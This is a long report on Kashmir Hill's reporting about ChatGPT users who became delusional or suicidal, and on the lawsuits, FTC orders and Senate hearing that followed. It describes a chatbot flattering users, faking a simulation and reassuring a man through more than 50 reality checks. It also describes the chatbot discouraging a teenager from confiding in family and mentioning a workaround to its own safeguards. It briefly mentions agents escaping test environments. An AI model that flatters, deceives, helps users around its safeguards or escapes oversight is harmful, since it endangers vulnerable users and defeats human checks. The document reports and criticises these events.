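# Lawsuits and Legislation on Companion Chatbots After Kashmir Hill's Reporting

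## What Kashmir Hill reported about ChatGPT users in crisis

A companion chatbot is a program that acts as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, recipes and spreadsheets, but some also come to use it as a companion. In 2025, a number of its users became delusional or suicidal during long conversations with it. By the end of the year, families and former users had sued OpenAI, a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from chatbot companies, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

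Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, brought several of the best-known cases to public attention. Her earlier work was largely about privacy and included a 2023 book on the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

The Times published Kashmir Hill's first relevant story, "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", on 13 June 2025. It was mainly about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant with no history of mental illness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Torres began by using the chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary by four former government technologists, also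 describes a man with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and later died in a confrontation with police.

The same day, the technology blogger John Gruber objected to Hill's opening sentence, which said that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) wrote that she had shown answers that fed Torres's delusions, but "zero evidence" that ChatGPT caused them. ChatGPT had also repeatedly suggested that users in distress email Hill, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, so the people who emailed her were not a random sample.

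### Allan Brooks

Hill had a much better record to work from for her next story. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), published on 8 August, reconstructed the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto. Brooks gave Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman an export of his whole ChatGPT history. They analysed more than 3,000 pages of it, covering 300 hours of conversation over 21 days in May 2025, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced over a million.

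The conversation began on 6 May with a question about pi, after Brooks's eight-year-old son had shown him a video. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, and ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". By midnight it was calling his vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary. When Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy".

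Over the following days, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments and power a levitation machine. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT faked a successful simulation. Brooks then wrote to security professionals and government agencies to warn them. When almost nobody answered, ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of his findings and told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". He skipped meals and slept little. He also asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

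Brooks stopped believing the theory after describing it to a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange.

Hill and Freedman read hundreds of pages of the logs, used AI systems to summarise them day by day, and wrote code to check the statistics. They also showed excerpts to outside experts. The mathematician Terence Tao found no merit in the formulas. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic. The paper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, a possible conflict of interest, but the transcript does not depend on the paper's good faith, because Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety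 researcher, later did his own study of it (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

### Adam Raine

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and the Times published Hill's *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). Adam, who lived in Rancho Santa Margarita, California, had finished his school year online because of a bowel condition and started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In late November 2024, he began telling it that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. Its early replies were sympathetic and hopeful.

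Hill reported that in January ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods when he asked for it. It also directed him to helplines many times and urged him to tell someone. But Adam learned to get round the safeguards with a workaround ChatGPT had mentioned, and some of its replies steered him away from his family. When he wrote in March that he wanted someone at home to find out and stop him, ChatGPT discouraged it: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." He died on 11 April 2025.

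Adam's father found the conversations on his son's phone. Hill spoke to the family and to specialists in suicide prevention, but the Raines declined to share the full transcript, and the exchanges she quoted came from their complaint. The record is less complete than the one for Brooks because lawyers chose the excerpts. Hill wrote that nobody could know with certainty why Adam took his life, and listed his isolation, medication and reading as possible factors alongside his hours with the chatbot. His parents believe he would be alive if not for ChatGPT.

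### What OpenAI knew and changed

The last of the four stories, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), focused on the company. Published that November, it drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began to receive odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked lieutenants to look into it. At the time, the company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

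In April OpenAI was testing versions of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A version known internally as HH did best in trials because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to flatter. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and users immediately complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong or unwell.

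OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks its April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of favourable user trials. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

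That update cannot have caused the cases above, because Adam Raine died two weeks before its release and Brooks asked about pi a week after its withdrawal. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic, as Altman had acknowledged.

The reporters also found much older warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got detailed, disturbing guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which outside psychiatrists judged safer. That month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo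 whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent.

### How a conversation spirals

"Delusional spiral" is a journalistic phrase, not a diagnosis, for a long exchange in which a chatbot and a user reinforce a false belief. Chandra and colleagues built a small mathematical model to test whether sycophancy alone could produce such a spiral, even in a user who reasons perfectly.

The user in the model starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that some claim is true. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5. With probability π, it chooses or invents the report that best supports what she has just said. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. She assumes every report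 is honest and revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Each report for the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 3/2, and each report against it divides them by 3/2. If she starts at even odds, twelve more reports for the claim than against it make her more than 99 percent certain of it, since 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. Each confirmation also makes her more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round and so to get another confirmation.

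Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Almost no users became 99 percent sure of the falsehood when π was 0, but half did when π was 1. Even at 0.1, the rate was significantly above the baseline. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the problem, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly.

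The simulated user has no friends, library or second chatbot to consult, but the simulation fits one feature of the Brooks case rather well. Brooks directed all 50 of his reality checks to the chatbot that had misled him, and he gave up the belief when he asked elsewhere.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy. Many of the 19 came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary users. The figure therefore describes bad cases and doesn't show how unusual they are.

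Stored memory can make a crisis worse. Since early 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's previous chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read part of the Brooks transcript, pointed out that this means a new chat doesn't really start fresh. OpenAI says that memory has worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

The length of a conversation also matters. A chatbot predicts its next reply from the conversation so far, and after hundreds of pages about a world-changing discovery, the most likely continuation is more of the same. Hill and Freedman tested this by giving excerpts of the Brooks conversation to Gemini and to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks presented it in a new conversation. Safeguards also weaken as conversations get longer. OpenAI's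 *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raine suit was filed, acknowledged that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

### How many people

Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, with nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The count establishes that such cases exist, but it is little help in estimating how common they are among hundreds of millions of users.

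The best available figures on scale come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users at the time, the first figure comes to 560,000 people and the second to about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

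These numbers suggest that the problem extends beyond a few anecdotes, but they don't resolve Gruber's objection. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some of them will type those thoughts into whatever they have open. To show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress, one would need to know how the same people would have fared without it, or how similar people who did not use it fared. The estimates are also sensitive to false positives, which OpenAI warns about. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would yield about 0.1 percent from errors alone, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

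OpenAI does not appear to have updated the shares since. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports a 50 percent improvement in safe responses on the company's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no new estimate of how many users are affected.

### The responses, and how to trace them

The main legal and official responses came in quick succession:

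- **26 August 2025:** Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.
- **11 September 2025:** the FTC orders seven companies, OpenAI among them, to hand over information about their chatbots.
- **16 September 2025:** a Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds a hearing on harm from AI chatbots.
- **13 October 2025:** California's governor signs SB 243, the companion chatbot law.
- **6 November 2025:** two legal groups file seven more suits against OpenAI, one of them on behalf of Allan Brooks.
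- **December 2025:** attorneys general from 42 states and territories write to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

There are three levels of evidence that Hill's reporting influenced any of these responses. The strongest is when the people responding cite one of her stories. The Georgetown brief says the June article prompted it, though the former officials who wrote it had already left government.

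The link to Hill's reporting is weaker when a response only involves someone she described. Matthew Raine, for example, testified at the Senate hearing, but he and his wife had found lawyers and prepared their complaint before the Times published anything about Adam.

The link between Hill's reporting and a response is weakest when the response merely came later, because other reporters also covered the subject that summer. According to the Online Journalism Awards, Julie Jargon of The Wall Street Journal published a profile in July 2025 of Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who was hospitalized with psychosis after ChatGPT encouraged his belief in a scientific breakthrough. Her colleagues Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler published an analysis of public ChatGPT logs in early August. A legislator or regulator who acted that autumn could have read any of these reports.

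## The Raine and Brooks lawsuits and the cases joined with them

The Raines' suit was the first to blame OpenAI for a suicide, but it followed a similar case against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued that company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her. The Tech Justice Law Project began preparing a suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and filed it for the Raines with the law firm Edelson on 26 August, but it has since left the case. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the two groups' lawyers wrote that the Raine suit "built in large part" on the Character.AI case.

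The lawyers had some reason to emphasize their own experience, but the dates support their account. Garcia sued almost eight months before Hill's first story about ChatGPT. That story may have encouraged the lawyers, but they already had a legal theory and a client whose case would test it.

### What the Raines have to prove

The Raines rely mainly on product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Their main claim in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., Complaint* (2025) is strict liability for a design defect, meaning that OpenAI's design made GPT-4o unreasonably dangerous. They have to show that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective when it reached Adam, that he used it in a foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death. They don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

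In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue both. They say OpenAI told the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant. They say ChatGPT's memory, human-like sympathy and sycophancy made Adam dependent on it. They also say it never ended a conversation about suicide, although it would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. The comparison is evidence that OpenAI could have built something safer, though cutting off a suicidal person is more dangerous than refusing to reproduce a book.

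The Raines also present message counts, which they attribute to OpenAI's monitoring systems. Between September 2024 and April 2025, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

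The figure of 1,275 is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts helpful mentions of suicide, such as replies that give a hotline number, along with harmful ones. The flags are more useful to the Raines because they suggest that OpenAI had enough information to step in. But the detection was inconsistent. The last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk.

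The Raines also cite safety scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. When testers requested self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single questions but only 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns, and Adam's conversations went on for months.

In a separate claim, failure to warn, the Raines allege that OpenAI did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. As evidence that it knew, they quote Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". They must also show that a warning would have made a difference, and they argue that it would have led them to supervise Adam's use or stop it.

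The Raines also bring both accusations as negligence claims, which concern the company's conduct. They have to show that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care and caused harm by failing to take it. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. This account comes partly from press reports, so they will need testimony or internal records to prove it at trial. If they can show that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety, they can also seek punitive damages.

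California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines say OpenAI broke the state's laws against encouraging suicide and against practising psychology without a licence. Plaintiffs must have lost money to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and the Raines cite the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus. The sum is small, but the claim would let a judge order changes to ChatGPT. The Raines want it to verify ages, offer parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm.

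The parents' wrongful death claim is for their own losses, including the loss of Adam's companionship and the cost of his funeral. They must prove that OpenAI's wrongful act or neglect caused his death, so this claim depends on their other claims. A related survival action covers what Adam suffered before he died.

In October 2025 the Raines made their accusation more serious, alleging in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide to keep people talking. They say that on 8 May 2024 it replaced a flat refusal with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

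The wording of the rules should be easy to establish, but OpenAI's motive for changing them will be harder. OpenAI could have dropped the flat refusal because it thought turning away someone in distress was cruel or dangerous. Adam's condition was also getting worse that spring, which alone might explain his increased use.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had risk factors for suicide before he began using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

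The referrals are good evidence that ChatGPT didn't simply ignore the danger, but they also imply that it detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Outsiders can't check either side's count because the full transcript is not public.

Adam's earlier risk factors matter for causation and may be OpenAI's best argument. They do not settle causation, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. A jury could find that Adam was already at risk and that ChatGPT made things worse.

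OpenAI's argument about its terms of use seems weaker the more foreseeable Adam's behaviour was. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and Hill reported that ChatGPT itself mentioned the workaround Adam used. The argument could still reduce any damages OpenAI has to pay, since California juries can assign part of the fault to the person who was harmed.

### Products, speech and Section 230

OpenAI could defeat some of these claims before trial by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, since strict product liability applies to products. Its filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have typically seen software as a service too, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota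 law journal.

Garcia's case gave the plaintiffs some encouragement. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. California courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a state court found that Facebook was more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim against it, while a federal court considered each feature separately.

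The Raines' complaints about memory and sycophancy fit the feature-by-feature approach well. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, their strict liability claims will fail. The negligence claims might survive, although the Facebook ruling shows that they could also fail.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, it is hard to trace a particular reply to a particular design choice. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative system produces some words rather than others. The Raines will probably need expert witnesses to link the features they criticise with ChatGPT's replies to Adam.

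Character.AI also argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert this right on their behalf, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She left that question open, so Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) overstates the decision when it reads it as a ruling that the output is not protected. The argument has since come up in a federal case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

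Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. Social media companies have often relied on it when sued over users' harmful posts. The defence fits ChatGPT less naturally because ChatGPT composes its own replies. An AI company could argue that those replies derive from users' prompts and from text that other people wrote, but plaintiffs can answer that they are suing over how the company designed the chatbot.

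Conway's ruling does not bind the California courts. She refused to let Character.AI appeal early, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. As a result, no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the two groups that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Four of the cases are about people who died by suicide, and survivors brought the other three.

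| Person | Age | Alleged harm | County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Los Angeles |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | San Francisco |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | Death | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles |

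The ages come from the lawyers' memorandum, which gives two different ones for Enneking.

The four bereaved families added a claim that the Raines had not made, negligence per se. Under this doctrine, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. The families cite California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. According to McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of their complaint, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT praised their son's preparations during a four-hour exchange just before his death. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. The claim is difficult because the families have to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, even though its employees did not write the replies.

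The plaintiffs use the term "AI-related delusional disorder" for what happened to all seven people, which is the lawyers' label and not an established diagnosis. Psychiatrists do diagnose delusional disorder, but the standard American manual requires delusions that last at least a month, and Brooks's conversation lasted 21 days.

Brooks makes the same claims as the Raines about defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, but does not claim wrongful death. His case is in some ways easier to prove because he can testify about what he believed and why, and his lawyers have the whole conversation.

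Brooks has to prove that he was seriously injured as well as what caused the injury, whereas in a case about a death nobody disputes the injury. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that he withdrew from his family and his business, and that the messages he sent at ChatGPT's urging devastated his reputation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* also lists involuntary hospital commitment and debt among the harms to survivors.

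These losses are harder to recover in court. California generally does not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so Brooks will probably have to prove a psychological injury and then tie his other losses to it. OpenAI can argue that his cannabis use contributed, as Nina Vasan suspected. It can also point out that he gave his name and transcript to The New York Times, which told far more people about his delusion than his own emails had.

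Brooks sued three months after Hill's story about him. The story may have helped him and his lawyers find each other, but that is a guess. The lawyers had been investigating harm from chatbots since July 2024, so they did not get the idea from Hill.

### One judge for all the cases

The lawyers behind the seven suits soon asked for a coordination proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and can still have a separate trial. The judge can settle shared legal questions once, and witnesses need not answer the same questions in every case. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 other people.

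On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request. His order covered twelve cases, which became Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, which was suing over a different death, opposed it. Murphy also stayed all the cases until a trial judge took over, so nobody could file discovery motions or continue to challenge the complaints until then. The Raines had the most to lose from a delay because their case was the oldest. The order made OpenAI's earlier request for a stay unnecessary.

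First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, including his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* recounts that Edelson, the Raines' law firm, filed the suit and that Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court about three weeks later.

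On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal one. OpenAI now has to defend itself in both state and federal court, but the judge did not find that ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

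The number of cases has kept growing. There were about two dozen in July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the state court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Tech Justice Law and its partners, having already filed a dozen, filed four more on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

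One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the chatbot led Mathias to believe a person with his character was bound to suffer. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model at least six months before Mathias died, so the case may test whether a newer model was also defective.

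Other private plaintiffs were hurt by people who had used ChatGPT. Seven families sued in federal court in April 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty more people who were at the school sued in September.

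These plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers. In the Florida State case, OpenAI denies that it had such a duty and says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases had no reported trial date, settlement, or ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

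## The Senate hearing, the FTC inquiry and the suits by state attorneys general

On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued OpenAI, the FTC announced that it was ordering seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots. Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee five days later. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over similar harms.

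### The FTC's orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information for studies that, according to the FTC, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". A company that receives a 6(b) order must answer the agency's questions in writing, even about things it has never made public. The orders to the chatbot companies set a 45-day deadline, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (2025). The FTC can't use a 6(b) order to fine a company for harming children, make it change a chatbot or declare that it broke the law, all of which require a separate investigation or a lawsuit.

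The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the seven companies belong to six corporate groups.

The FTC asked about eight subjects, which fall into four groups:

- **Money and data:** how the companies profit from users' engagement, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.
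- **Design:** how the chatbots turn what users write into replies, and how the companies develop and approve characters.
- **Safety:** how the companies test for harm before and after release, and what they do to reduce it, particularly for children.
- **Warnings and rules:** what the companies tell users and parents, and how they enforce their own rules, including age limits.

Holyoak (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC wanted to know, among other things, how long each age group spends with companion chatbots, which characters are most popular and how often minors have sexual conversations with them. Nobody outside the companies has good figures on these. The answers would show how common risky use is, but not how much harm it causes.

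The study is mostly about minors, so it largely leaves out adults like Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026), who lead the Special Committee on Aging, wrote to the FTC in February with concerns about chatbots' effects on older adults and people with disabilities.

The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders. President Trump had removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners earlier that year, as Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* notes, so the vote doesn't show agreement between the parties. OpenAI and Character.AI both promised to cooperate. In Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, Ashley Gold called the inquiry a rare rebuke to the industry from the Trump administration, but thought little might change unless the FTC went after a specific company.

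In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report on the agency's inquiry was still to come. He said it would give lawmakers evidence beyond anecdotes and inform the agency's enforcement, but he signalled a cautious approach first. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published the report or brought a case based on the study. This is slow but not unusual. In December 2020 the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its report in September 2024.

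The FTC has opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links it to wider fears about AI, including incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises the CBS and ABC reports, says officials are examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October. The investigation could lead to penalties, but it is not known to concern companion chatbots, so it would be a mistake to count it as a result of the 2025 study.

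It is unclear whether Hill's reporting prompted the FTC's study, but one commissioner plainly used it. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with Adam Raine's death and cites Hill's story about him in its first footnote. But Meador took his most damaging quotations from the Raines' complaint, which was public regardless of Hill's story. He also cited several other reporters, including Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who revealed on 14 August 2025 that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meador added that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later inquiries found violations.

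Holyoak's statement is evidence that Hill's stories did not play a large role in prompting the FTC study. Holyoak cited articles in The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal about sexual conversations with minors, and her own speeches of 22 April and 4 June 2025, in which she had urged the FTC to study companion chatbots. The idea for the study therefore predates Hill's stories, which began on 13 June, though Hill's account of Adam may have strengthened Meador's support for it.

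### What the parents told the Senate

Five people testified on 16 September before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Three were parents: Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a mother who used the name Jane Doe. The other two were Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. None of the five worked for a chatbot company.

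In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told the senators that he and his wife had thought ChatGPT was a study tool. When they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Raine's one request was that OpenAI either guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. No company could honestly guarantee that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, so in practice he was asking for the withdrawal. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers after the hearing, Raine (2025) added that standards for teenagers should put safety and mental health ahead of profit and engagement.

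Raine also told the subcommittee that, by Altman's estimate, 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. In an interview with Tucker Carlson, Altman had started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world did. He thus assumed that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so his estimate can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that rate. Raine's complaint that OpenAI did not call parents or the authorities when it detected a crisis does not depend on the estimate.

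Garcia testified that Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, Sewell Setzer III, and that the company had designed them "to keep children like him endlessly engaged", according to K-12 Dive. Doe said that Apple's store presented the Character.AI app as "fun and safe" for children 12 and over. According to *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, she said her son had been happy before he downloaded the app and changed within months. Her complaint about the age rating resembles the claims that states later made against OpenAI.

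The experts said teenagers might be especially vulnerable because they learn social skills from other people, and a chatbot that imitates empathy can take the place of those relationships, according to Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 9-16-25 Senate Judiciary* (2025). Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, wrote that independent researchers need to test chatbots for safety, but the companies' terms of service leave them unsure whether such testing is legal. Protecting those researchers would be an inexpensive way for Congress to get evidence that doesn't come from the companies or from plaintiffs' lawyers.

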